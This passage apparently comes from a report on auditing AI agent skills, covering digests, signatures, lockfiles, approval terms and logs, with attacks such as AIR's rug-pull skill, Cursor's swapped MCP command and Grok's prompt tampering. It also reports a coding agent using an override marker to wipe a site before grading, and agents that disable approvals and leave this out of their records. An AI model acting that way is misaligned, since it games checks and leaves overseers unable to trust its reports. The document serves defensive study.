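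The guard had a loophole that let the coding agent override it with a special marker. In round 7, the agent used the marker on commands that wiped a working website just before the grading program checked the site. Meanwhile, the overall score had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0%. The editing agent kept the guard and closed the loophole. The next score, 77.0%, was the highest in the experiment.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. With two attempts per task, that is an increase from 124 to 137 successes out of 178. OpenAI's Codex, a harness designed by people, scored 71.9% overall but did better on the 30 hardest tasks, with 56.7% against 53.3%. Two other automated methods that began from the same starting harness reached 68.9% and 72.3%.

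The 77.0% probably overstates performance somewhat, because it is the best of ten rounds and was measured on the same tasks used to tune the system. Transfer to other settings is a fairer test. With no further edits, the harness improved the scores of models from three other families on the same tasks by 5.1 to 10.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a different set of 500 code-repair tasks, it scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the starting harness, a difference of two tasks. It also used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes).

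Lin and colleagues also added individual components to the starting harness. The new memory alone raised the score to 75.3%, the new tools to 73.0% and the new middleware to 71.9%, while the new system prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%. The three separate gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Components that each help can duplicate or interfere with one another, so a record of test results should list what else was installed during the test.

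The editing agent predicted benefits much better than damage. In the table, precision is the share of its predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes that it had predicted.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edit will break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

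Over nine rounds, the editing agent named 43 tasks as likely to break. Five of them did, as did 40 tasks it had not named. An author's own list of risks is therefore worth recording, but it cannot replace tests of behaviour that already works. If the publisher of refund-helper 1.5 had written such an entry, it would almost certainly have listed faster refunds as an expected benefit, but it might well have omitted the risk of paying customers who were not owed a refund.

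### Why usefulness does not authorise wider use

Suppose refund-helper 1.4 had drafted 500 correct refunds for the support team. That record would be a good reason to keep the skill there. It would not justify letting the billing team use the skill, because billing may have different limits and kinds of customers, or letting the skill send money.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers. They use "promotion" to mean that something learned in one episode takes on a more lasting, general or active role, for example when a note about one customer becomes a rule for all. They consider a promotion safe only if somebody has authorised the new role, the original safety conditions still hold in the new setting, nobody has discarded the evidence against it, and the link back to the source remains traceable.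 Task success satisfies none of these conditions. They add that a demonstration of what an agent can do is evidence of safety only if the test also measured something relevant to safety, such as whether the agent stayed within its authority.

Failed runs are the easiest evidence to lose, because they look like clutter once a working version exists. A reviewer needs them to judge how selectively the successes were reported. Suppose an agent writes 20 worthless skills, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If it tests each skill once, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A reviewer who sees only the passing skill can't tell that luck could easily explain the result. Failed runs also show the conditions where a skill does not work, which its approval scope should state.

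Support can also be false from the start. If an attacker gets misleading text into one run, the agent may store it as a lesson and follow it in later runs. Those runs may count as successes by the usual measure, so the lesson gathers many supporting runs that all come from one planted source. Rules that count observations offer little protection against this. A reviewer has to trace the supporting runs through the provenance links and count the independent sources.

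The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose later runs followed the false memory entry from the earlier example, which waives review of refunds under $100. No one would review those refunds, so no one would object to them, and the lack of objections would look like evidence that the refunds were correct.

### What 20 clean trial runs would show

Suppose the company had tested refund-helper 1.5 in 20 trial runs before installing it. The skill sent 20 refunds, and a person confirmed that each customer was owed the money. This is good evidence against a frequent fault. If the skill paid the wrong person half the time, the chance of 20 correct runs would be about one in a million.

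The trial is much less informative about rare harm. If each run has the same probability p of a harmful refund, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing none in 20 runs is (1 − p)^20. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Twenty clean runs are therefore consistent with a harmful refund in up to 13.9% of cases. At that rate, five or six of the 40 refunds that version 1.5 sent would have been harmful. The next table shows how likely a trial of this size is to miss a lower rate.

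| True rate of harmful refunds | Chance that 20 trial runs show none | Chance of at least one among 40 real refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 99% |
| 5% | 36% | 87% |
| 1% | 82% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 4% |

Bringing the upper bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and bringing it below 0.1% takes 2,995. Discarding a bad result makes the calculated bound too low. If the team had made 21 runs and dropped the one that went wrong, the correct bound would be 20.7% instead of 13.9%.

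Even these figures are only useful if the trial requests resemble the real ones. If all 20 were about late parcels, the trial doesn't show what happens when a customer asks twice for the same refund. It also can't show that version 1.5 is an improvement, because that requires comparing its results with those of version 1.4 or the staff alone on the same requests.

The company can learn more from a few deliberately difficult cases, such as a duplicate request, an order already refunded, or a claim for $101. These test the situations where a harmful refund is most likely, though they do not yield a failure rate. For harm too rare to find by testing, it is more practical to restrict the action, for example by having a person approve each payment.

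An honest source evidence entry for this invented trial might read:

> Refund-helper 1.5 (digest begins 7c1e) made 20 trial runs with the language model release of 1 August. A person checked every refund and found none harmful, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful refunds is 13.9%. We excluded no runs. All requests concerned late parcels. We did not test duplicate requests or amounts over $100, and we did not compare the results with version 1.4.

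## How can an auditor trust that the record matches what was installed?

The trial entry for refund-helper 1.5 identifies the tested files by their digest. If the files on the support team's machine produce the same digest, they are the files that were tested. A name, a version number or a provenance note inside SKILL.md cannot establish this, because anyone who edits a skill can leave them unchanged.

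An auditor can use five kinds of check on the files themselves:

| Check | What a match proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| File digest | The file has the same bytes as the one someone measured earlier. | Who wrote the file, and whether it is safe |
| Tree digest | The whole folder has the same files, names and contents. | What the agent fetches from outside the folder |
| Lockfile | The installed versions are the ones on the list. | Whether someone changed the list and the files together |
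| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed these exact files. | How the files make an agent behave |
| Build attestation | A named platform made the package from a named source. | Whether that source is the right one, or any good |

### A one-line change that the digest catches

Software usually computes a digest with SHA-256, a hash function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 digest, although such files could exist in theory.

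A skill is a folder, so it needs a tree digest. Software computes the digest of each file, lists the file paths and digests in a fixed order, and computes the digest of that list. Because the list includes the paths, renaming or moving a file also changes the tree digest.

Suppose, in the invented example, that someone edits the installed copy of refund-helper 1.4. In SKILL.md, the line "Draft refunds of up to $100" becomes "Draft refunds of up to $1,000". The version number stays at 1.4. These digests are also invented:

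| File | Digest on record | Digest on disk |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 51d7… | e802… |
| refund-policy.md | 0b6c… | 0b6c… |
| scripts/draft.py | f39a… | f39a… |
| Whole folder | a94b… | 36ce… |

The folder's digest no longer matches, so this is not the approved copy. The file digests narrow the change to SKILL.md, and comparing that file with the saved copy shows which line changed. Without a saved copy, the auditor would know only that the file had changed. Correcting a spelling mistake would also change the digest, as would a program that converts line endings when it copies files, so the auditor has reason to check what changed before assuming an attack.

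The record has to hold the full digest. A digest shortened to four hexadecimal characters to fit in a table has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker could make trivial variations of a malicious file until one matched. This would take an ordinary computer less than a second.

### Lockfiles and secure installations

An agent usually has several skills, and some depend on others. A lockfile records the exact version and digest of each skill. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines lockfiles mathematically, starting from the idea of a secure installation.

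An installation I is a set of pairs (s, v), where s is a skill and v is a version. Cap(s, v) is the set of permissions that this version needs, such as network access, and A is the set of permissions that the company allows. The installation is secure if it meets three conditions:

- Completeness: if a skill in I depends on another skill, I contains a suitable version of that other skill.
- Consistency: no skill in I conflicts with anything else in I.
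- Capability safety: Cap(s, v) ⊆ A for every pair in I, so no skill needs a permission that the company has not allowed.

A lockfile is then a triple (I, H, M). I is a secure installation, and H gives the SHA-256 digest of each skill version in it. M holds metadata: how the software chose the versions, the allowed set A, the time, and the version of the tool. When someone installs from the lockfile, the installer recomputes each digest and checks that

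sha256(content(s, v)) = H(s, v)

Ordinary package managers have no equivalent of the third condition. For refund-helper, A might contain permissions to read orders and create drafts. Version 1.5 also needs permission to send refunds, so no secure installation can include it. The program that selects versions would keep 1.4, or report that no solution exists if someone required 1.5.

This result depends on an accurate Cap. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, works from the commands, web addresses, environment variables and code it can extract from a skill. Its guarantee does not cover how a model interprets plain-language instructions. If version 1.5 differed from 1.4 by one English sentence telling the agent to send refunds with a tool it already had, the analysis could miss the new permission and the lockfile could list 1.5 as secure.

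Bhardwaj generated lockfiles twice for each of ten configurations of 3 to 50 skills, and each pair was byte-for-byte identical. A difference between two lockfiles therefore points to a real change in what the company has installed. But a lockfile also pins skills that someone chose by mistake. In a test on artificial skills, SkillFortify caught four of the eight with misleadingly familiar names and none of the eight that took the name of a company's internal package.

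The installer's check also runs only once, at installation. The edited copy of version 1.4 would have passed that check, so an auditor has to recompute the digests later. Even then, someone who can write to both the skill folder and the lockfile can change them to match.

### Signatures

A signature lets an auditor detect when an intruder has changed both a file and its recorded digest. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the new digest.

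The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). A manifest lists every file with its digest, and one signature covers the whole manifest. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the original files. OMS began with machine-learning models, and NVIDIA now uses it to sign skill folders. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) presents OMS as a chain of custody for data sets and agent workflows too.

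Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes four signing options, which differ in how much they reveal about the signer. With a raw key, the company must already know whose key it is. A self-signed certificate adds a name, but only the signer vouches for it. If a certificate authority issues the certificate, the authority vouches for the name. The fourth option, Sigstore, is a free signing service that lets people sign without keeping a long-term key. The signer logs in to an existing account, and the service issues a short-lived certificate for that identity and records the signature in a public log. Someone who steals the account can sign as its owner.

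A genuine signature does not show how a skill behaves. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) compares trusting a skill because it is signed to assuming that a program contains no malware because its vendor signed it. He proposes that the harness treat every skill as unverified until someone has examined or tested its behaviour.

Old signatures also remain valid, so an attacker could try to reinstall an old version with a known fault. To prevent this, Metere's design rejects any signed version older than one the harness has already seen. For refund-helper, that rule would block a return from 1.5 to 1.4. To restore 1.4, the company would have to sign its files again under a higher version number.

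### Build attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about a file or package. in-toto is a general format for such statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification of what they must contain to give a particular level of assurance. Its provenance statement names the platform that built a package, the process it used, and the main source. There are three levels above zero:

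- At Build Level 1, the statement exists but may be unsigned. It helps people catch mistakes, but is trivial to forge.
- At Build Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the statement, which protects against tampering after the build.
- At Build Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps. This protects against tampering during the build.

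A skill made of text and scripts may need no building beyond packing the folder into an archive. Under SLSA, this counts as a build, so an attestation can still link the archive to a specific revision in a repository. Version 1.2 of the specification adds a separate track for how that revision was created, including its history and the controls on who can change it.

An attestation is useful only to someone who knows which source to expect. In the skills.sh campaign, an accurate attestation for the cloned Paperclip skills would have named the look-alike organisation. A user who checked only that the attestation was valid would have installed the skills anyway. SLSA also does not address code quality or producers who deliberately publish malicious software, and a package's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies.

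Companies can sign their own attestations with Sigstore's Cosign tool, which supports several kinds of in-toto statements. A company could use the generic kind to state that the support manager approved the files with a given digest.

### Instructions that change after review

All five checks concern files the company already holds. Suppose refund-helper 1.4 told the agent to read the current limit from a web page instead of stating it. If someone changed the page from $100 to $1,000, the result would be the same as the one-line edit to SKILL.md, but the folder's digest would still begin a94b, the lockfile would match and the signature would verify.

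The security firm AIR demonstrated this gap with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design web pages with Google's Stitch tool. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo described the demonstration in AIR's report *The Story of Skills* on 22 June 2026. AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under the repository's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

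The skill told agents to install additional software by following documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's documentation. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used this to count the agents it reached, according to The Hacker News (2026).

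AIR claims that it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of every one. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. AIR's account of its method has better support. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the skill's submission on GitHub and found no malicious code in the file, which was still available in September. The Next Web adds that the scanners AIR named check only the submitted package.

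By its own count, AIR also found more than 17,800 public add-ons that take instructions from unverified outside sources, SiliconANGLE reports. The figure measures exposure to possible harm, since most of those sources may be harmless.

Remote tool servers create the same problem. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes "rug-pull" attacks, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. Pinning the skill's version is not enough by itself, because AIR did not need to change the skill.

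The simplest remedy is to copy the page into the skill folder, where the digest covers it. If the content has to stay current, the harness can save every page it fetches in the run record, with the digest and time. This helps because an auditor who visits the address later may find that the page has changed again, or that the server sends browsers something different from what it sent the agent. Many pages change daily for innocent reasons, so an alert for every new digest would soon be useless. Restricting which addresses the agent can reach and keeping copies for investigation is more practical.

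### Hash-chained logs

Updates, approvals and fetched pages belong in a log, which needs protection of its own. An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. A hash chain makes later edits visible by including the previous entry's digest in the calculation of each new one. If eₙ is the nth entry, its digest is

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 5, its digest changes and no longer matches the one that entry 6 contains. To hide the edit, they must recompute the digest of every later entry. A person with full control of the log can do this, or can remove the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. Regularly sending the latest digest to someone outside that person's control prevents them from hiding either change to the entries that digest covers.

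Metere requires a chained entry each time the harness decides on an action. His threat model excludes attackers who have compromised the log's storage, so copies of the digest kept outside that storage remain important. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the automatic updater had installed refund-helper 1.5 without writing an entry, the chain would still pass verification.

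### Matching changes and log entries in both directions

To find missing and false log entries, Metere proposes a test he calls the biconditional. Someone compares the affected systems before and after a run and lists the changes. The test checks this list against the log entries for irreversible actions that the harness approved and completed. It reduces each item to its operation and target, such as "refund, order 8812". The log passes if both sets contain the same items the same number of times.

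Suppose the payment system shows the 40 refunds from the invented example. If the log has 38 matching entries, two payments bypassed the log. If it has 41 entries, one is false or describes a payment that silently failed. If the log lists order 8812 but the money went to order 8821, the log and the payment system each have an entry that the other lacks.

The test does not compare amounts, so a $1,000 payment passes even if the harness approved $100. It also cannot detect an agent that reads confidential data and leaks it without changing anything. If an outsider alters the same systems during the run, their changes can look like the agent's. A match does not show that a person authorised the refunds, because the harness may have approved all 40 automatically.

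An auditor can apply the same comparison to installed capabilities by taking snapshots of the skill folders and memory. For the week of the update to refund-helper 1.5, the comparison should show 14 changes: the update, the 12 memory entries and the derived skill. Each should have a log entry. But snapshots show only net changes. If someone installed a skill on Tuesday and removed it on Thursday without logging either step, weekly snapshots would show nothing. More frequent snapshots would miss fewer of these changes.

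Metere evaluated the test on his own software in two ways. The first was a simulation with 10 to 200 files, 2 to 8 agents and 5 to 25 rounds of activity. He ran each of 27 combinations of these settings 200 times in each of five scenarios. One scenario had no faults, and the other four had one each: an unlogged change, a forged entry, an action that silently failed, or an action on the wrong target. Across the 27,000 runs, the test raised no false alarms and missed no faults. This mainly confirms that the code implements the definition, since each of these faults creates a mismatch by design.

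For the second evaluation, models from ten families wrote 9,724 requests for agents connected to the messaging services Discord and Telegram. About half were adversarial, and an unprotected system blocked none of those. Metere's open-source harness, which combines the two-way test with an audit log and a scanner for sensitive data, caught 76.3% of the adversarial requests and wrongly blocked no legitimate ones. A version with an additional behaviour monitor caught 80.2% and wrongly blocked 0.6% of legitimate requests.

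He attributes the misses to requests that the models failed to make recognisably harmful, and reports that the harness caught every request with a recognisable fault. But he excludes requests whose operation and target looked benign, which are the ones the two-way test cannot catch. The experiment also does not separate the test's effect from the scanner's.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

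The two-way test needs evidence from a source other than the agent. If the agent writes both the log and the description of what changed, it can make the two agree. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that can disable an approval requirement and then omit that change from the record. An agent that misunderstands the result of a command will also log it wrongly, even without bad intent. A 2026 investigation found some agent transcripts unreliable as evidence of what the agents had done.

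Gertler and colleagues recommend keeping an append-only log where the agent cannot write. They caution that protected storage does not prove that the log is complete or that each entry matches the action taken. The software that carries out a change should therefore record it, and a separate process should regularly compare the log with the actual configuration. The recorder should also log its own identity and the starting state at the beginning of each run, and number its entries so that gaps are visible. If it cannot observe a component, it should record that.

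Metere also requires the harness to log any attempt by an agent to edit a skill it has loaded. The log must include the digests before and after the edit and the operator's decision, even if the operator refuses. An auditor can then see what the agent tried to change as well as what it changed.

For refund-helper, the payment tool server should log each refund under an account that the support team's agent cannot use. A nightly job on another machine can recompute the skill folder's digest and send it to the finance team with the latest log digest. The payment provider's statement gives the auditor a list of refunds that neither the agent nor the support team can edit.

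## What exactly does an approval cover?

Digests and protected logs can establish which files a company installed and what the agent did with them. To decide whether the company had permitted this, an auditor needs the terms of the approval. In the refund-helper record, the only terms are that the support manager approved version 1.4 for the support team, to draft refunds of up to $100. These terms leave it unclear whether two $80 drafts for the same order break the limit, whether the approval still holds next year, and whether it covers a version 1.4.1 that only corrects a spelling mistake.

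A full approval has eight parts. The entries below continue the invented example.

| Part | Approval of refund-helper 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Approver and authority | The support manager, who may choose tools for the support team but may not authorise payments |
| Exact version | Version 1.4, digest begins a94b (the full digest is on file) |
| Permitted actions | Read orders and create refund drafts. All drafts for one order may total at most $100. Sending refunds is not permitted. |
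| Data | The order and refund history of the customer who made the request |
| Users and projects | The support team, through its own agent only |
| Duration | 3 August 2026 to 31 January 2027 |
| Conditions | A staff member checks every draft before sending it. The agent runs on the language model release of 1 August. |
| Updates | Not included. Each new version needs its own approval. |

Version 1.5 falls outside this approval in four ways. It has a different digest, it sends refunds, no staff member checks them first, and it arrived as an update. Even a $20 refund to a customer who was owed the money was therefore unauthorised. The support manager could not have authorised the refunds by approving version 1.5 afterwards, because only finance can authorise payments.

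Writing the terms down does not enforce them. The automatic updater installed version 1.5 at 02:10 without approval, and the payment server accepted the refunds because the agent's credential allowed them. Each term needs a control outside the skill. The harness can refuse to load files with a different digest and suspend the skill when the approval expires. The payment server can refuse to send refunds and reject drafts above the limit.

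The company also has to keep old terms after it changes them. If it lowers the limit to $50 in October, an auditor examining August's drafts still needs the $100 figure. Xia and colleagues argue that, for permission rules in general, reconstructing a past decision requires the policy that applied at the time, or at least an identifiable version of it.

Some platforms already tie approval to exact files. *SkillFab* (Xu, Cai et al., 2026) describes a system where users, including AI agents, submit skills and maintainers approve them. Administrators assign these roles. A maintainer reviews a stored copy of the files from one specific revision, and any changes the author makes in response go through review as a new revision. This establishes who approved a skill and which version they approved. But SkillFab's maintainers decide only whether to publish a skill, so a company that installs it still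 has to decide who may use it, for what and for how long. The three case studies show that the process works from end to end, but do not measure how many faults the maintainers catch.

### How agents read the allowed-tools field

The allowed-tools field in a skill's metadata can also carry a kind of approval. The product that loads the skill determines whether listing tools there grants any permission.

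Anthropic's Claude Code documentation page *Extend Claude with skills* gives the example of a skill that commits changes to a code repository (saves them as a new revision). The skill lists three commands, git add, git commit and git status, which Claude can run without asking when a user invokes the skill. This permission ends when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions remain in the conversation. Claude may still try to follow them on a later turn, and the user's ordinary permission settings then determine whether it has to ask first. Invoking the skill again renews the permission for that turn.

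A skill can also register hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, and these stay active for the rest of the session. Invoking one skill can therefore have three effects that last for different lengths of time, and a single "duration" entry would be correct for at most one of them.

The field also affects who gives approval. Claude Code applies the list in a repository's skills even during an unattended run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill can give itself broad access this way. In practice, anyone who can add a skill to a shared repository can approve tools on behalf of the people who use it there, unless an administrator has turned the field off for such skills.

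A skill's list of pre-approved tools can be much broader than its task. The documentation for GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, describes a skill for converting images. The skill needs to run only one script, but it can pre-approve the whole shell. Xia and colleagues note that accepting this extends trust well beyond the conversion script. The Claude Code documentation shows a narrower rule that matches only the skill's own script. That rule identifies the script by its location, so it would still match after someone changed what the script does.

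Products differ in what they do with such declarations:

| Product | Effect of a skill's declarations on permissions |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Pre-approves the listed tools for one turn |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Pre-approves the listed tools |
| Hermes Agent | Passes the environment variables that the skill declares into the sandbox |
| OpenClaw | Can add programs that the skill refers to to a list of permitted programs |
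| OpenAI Codex, Microsoft Agent Framework, Snowflake Cortex Agents | No documented effect |
| Deep Agents | Includes the list of tools in the model's prompt, but changes no permissions |

The last row comes from a test by Xia and colleagues on Deep Agents, an open-source harness from LangChain. They gave it the same skill with three different declarations: one listed the shell tool, one listed only file reading, and one listed nothing. The harness treated all three alike. When no approval was required, the skill's script could run under any of the declarations. When the shell required approval, listing the shell tool did not suppress the approval request.

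Suppose refund-helper 1.5 listed the tool for sending refunds. Claude Code could then send refunds without a permission prompt during the turn that invoked the skill, unless another rule blocked them. In Deep Agents, the same file would not remove any permission prompts. What a skill may do can therefore change when it moves between products, even if its digest stays the same, so an approval should also name the product and its version.

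### How well declarations match the files

An approver who has no time to read every script may rely on the author's declaration. Pandey and colleagues found that, of the 770 listings that declared any tools, only 22% matched what their files could do. 59% understated it, 39% overstated their needs in at least one respect, and about a fifth did both.

Pandey and colleagues explain that an understated declaration misleads the reviewer, but the agent still asks before it uses the unlisted tools. An overstated one removes prompts for tools that the skill does not need. Skill authors mostly understated shell and network access and overstated file reading. The comparison left out credentials and environment variables, which an approver might well care about most, because the format has no machine-checkable way to declare access to them.

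Listings on the registry ClawHub declared tools more often than those on skillsmp, but their declarations were less accurate. On ClawHub, 17.7% of readable listings declared tools, and 88% of those understated what the files could do. The corresponding figures for skillsmp were 9.9% and 31%. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, built and operates the scanner that produced these figures. Pandey and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and add that no outside party has evaluated the scanner.

 

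*Trust No Skill*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, also found frequent mismatches, using a different method. It compared declarations with code and instructions for all 49,943 skills in the OpenClaw registry, using a fixed list of 29 capabilities. Declarations included claims in a skill's description as well as its formal metadata. The study found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of the skills.

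Unit 42 then sorted 163,754 mismatches by likely cause, attributing 81.1% to developers' oversights, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent. The second figure needs caution because a classifier assigned the causes without running the skills, and researchers who ran and reviewed suspicious skills from two other registries confirmed only 0.16% of their collection as malicious. The breakdown may still help an approver decide where to look, since the classifier judged 56% of mismatches involving credentials to be hostile, compared with 10% of those involving files.

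For refund-helper, even an accurate list of tools would be too coarse. The list could separate drafting from sending only if the payment server offered them as two tools, and it could not record a $100 limit or a team's name. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could instead derive a profile of capabilities from the files and bind it to the version inspected, but they have not built such a system.

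### A second route to a protected file

A rule against an action works only if it covers every way of performing that action. Xia and colleagues tested this in Deep Agents with a skill that produces a small report. Its script adds the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but can also overwrite a file in a protected folder. They set a rule that denied all writing to that folder.

The rule blocked the agent's built-in file tool but not the shell, which the script used to overwrite the same file. The Deep Agents documentation does explain that the rule applies only to the built-in file tools. Still, an approver who saw "writing denied" in the settings could easily have concluded that the file was safe.

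Xia and colleagues then required approval for every shell command. Rejecting the harmful command left the file intact, and approving the report command produced the correct total of 6. Both commands used the same script, so approving the script by name would have covered the harmful command too. The approver had to check what each command would do.

These tests replaced the model with a script that always proposed the same commands, and the human approver with scripted decisions. They therefore show what the harness enforces, but not how often a model would try the second route or a person would notice it. For refund-helper, the company should check whether the agent can send a refund without the payment tool, for example through a shell command that uses the same credential.

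### A preview that did not match the change

Xia and colleagues ran a second set of tests on Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research that can revise its own skills. When its approval setting is on, Hermes holds each proposed change in a separate store until someone approves or rejects it.

Most of the process worked. The current skill stayed the same while a proposal was waiting and after a rejection. After a valid revision was approved in the test, Hermes installed exactly that text. After a malformed revision was approved, it failed a structural check and the old version stayed in place. A record should have separate entries for "approved" and "installed", because an approved revision is not always installed.

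Hermes failed to preview changes that replaced a skill's whole text. It showed the same failed preview for valid and malformed proposals but installed the valid ones on approval, so an approver would have agreed to text that the preview had not shown. The preview code treated the new text as a search-and-replace edit with nothing to search for, while the approval code treated it as a complete replacement.

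Hermes also recorded the skill's digests before and after each change without linking them to the proposal or the decision to approve it, so the test program had to make those connections itself. An auditor with only the native log could prove that the skill had changed and identify both versions, but could not prove that anyone had approved the second one. A shared reference number on the proposal, the decision and the installed version would provide the missing links. These findings apply to the versions that Xia and colleagues tested, and later releases may behave differently.

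### Cursor and the approval that outlived its contents

In 2025, the code editor Cursor had a flaw that came from tying approvals to names. Cursor lets a project include a configuration file for MCP tool servers, in which each entry has a name, a command that runs on the user's computer, and optional arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each server the first time it appeared.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor remembered only the name of the approved server. The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, demonstrated an attack in four steps:

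1. The attacker adds a server with a harmless command to a shared repository.
2. A colleague opens the project and approves the server.
3. The attacker keeps the name but replaces the command with one that gives the attacker remote control of the computer.
4. The colleague downloads the change or reopens the project, and Cursor runs the new command without asking.

The command ran again each time the colleague opened the project. Cursor confirmed in an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that an attacker could swap the command without triggering a warning. The attacker needed existing permission to write to the shared repository or to files on the user's machine, according to *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The flaw affected Cursor versions up to 1.2.4.

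Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. When Charikov and colleagues tested the new version, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new request for approval.

That fixes the problem for the configuration itself. But a command can start a script stored elsewhere, so the approval should cover that script's digest too.

Some products install changes to approved skills by design. When a user signs in to Claude Code with a claude.ai account, Claude Code downloads the skills enabled on that account. According to Anthropic, it then checks for edits about every ten minutes while the user is working and updates the skills in the running session. This is convenient for a team that trusts whoever manages the account. But if a company's approval excludes updates, the company has to turn off syncing or install the skill another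 way.

### An unapproved change to Grok's instructions

In the Cursor case, a user had at least approved an earlier command. In May 2025, xAI reported an unapproved change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the harness supplies to the model in every conversation.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone modified the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, according to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok's replies that week included claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that someone had circumvented its code review process for prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had since reversed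 the change.

A similar incident had occurred in February, when Grok briefly avoided sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed a prompt change that an employee made without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Both explanations come from xAI. If they are accurate, xAI had a review process, but its live system would accept a prompt that had not been through it. A stricter system would compare the prompt's digest with that of the last approved text and refuse to load the prompt if they differed. An employee who avoided the review could then edit the file, but the change would not reach users.

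xAI promised additional checks on changes by employees and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review each change. Publication may help outsiders notice a bad instruction, but only if the published text is the text in use. Someone who can change the live prompt without review may also be able to leave the public copy alone.

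### Approving each change or a class of changes

Cursor's fix and refund-helper's approval both require a new decision for every change. This is the easiest rule to audit, because each installed digest should have its own approval. It also produces many approval requests for changes that do not matter, such as an added space.

People may stop reading approval requests that are nearly always harmless. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that users get used to security and permission warnings, and they think repeated warnings at installation are unlikely to be a sufficient control. They did not measure this effect for skills, and they leave to future work whether a capability profile would serve users better than repeated prompts. The case against approving every change therefore rests on evidence from other warnings and on the work of approving changes to a library that changes hundreds of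 times a day.

The alternative, which some regulators also use, is to approve a class of changes in advance, but the class is hard to define. In ordinary software, a company might reasonably approve all edits to the documentation without reviewing them. In a skill, the documentation contains the instructions the agent follows, so changing "$100" to "$1,000" in SKILL.md is a small edit with a large effect. The class therefore can't safely be defined by the size of an edit or the type of file.

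A better basis is what the skill could do at worst. An invented class approval for refund-helper might read:

> Until 31 January 2027, the support team's agent may install new versions of refund-helper if the publisher's signature is valid, the version uses no tools beyond those of version 1.4, and it passes the replay tests. The agent's payment credential must allow only draft refunds, totaling at most $100 per order. A staff member must check each draft before sending it. The support manager must approve any other version separately, and finance must approve any version that sends refunds.

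Version 1.5 should fail the condition on tools. If it disguised the call and passed, the payment server would still block the refunds. The company might get a week of poor drafts, but staff could catch them before any money moved. The credential provides most of this protection, because it works even when the checks on the skill are wrong.

Class approvals have their own weaknesses. Each update can look acceptable next to the previous one, yet a series of them can produce a very different skill, so the tests should compare every new version with version 1.4. The staff who check drafts may also become habituated, which would only move the problem. The company could test for this by occasionally inserting a draft with a known error and seeing whether anyone stops it.

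Standing prohibitions should also override any class approval. In Claude Code, which does this for individual tool calls, a company can write a hook that automatically allows certain calls, but Anthropic explains that Claude Code still applies any rules that deny a call or require a prompt. A company could use a deny rule to block refunds even when a hook allows them.

The record for each automatic update should hold the update's digest, its test results and the reference number of the class approval. If the company later finds that the class was too broad, it can use that number to list every version admitted under the approval and suspend those still in use.

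## Where is the capability installed, and which version ran?

To suspend a version, a company has to find every copy of it. An agent can load skills from several folders, and two of them may hold different versions of a skill under the same name.

### Where agents look for skills

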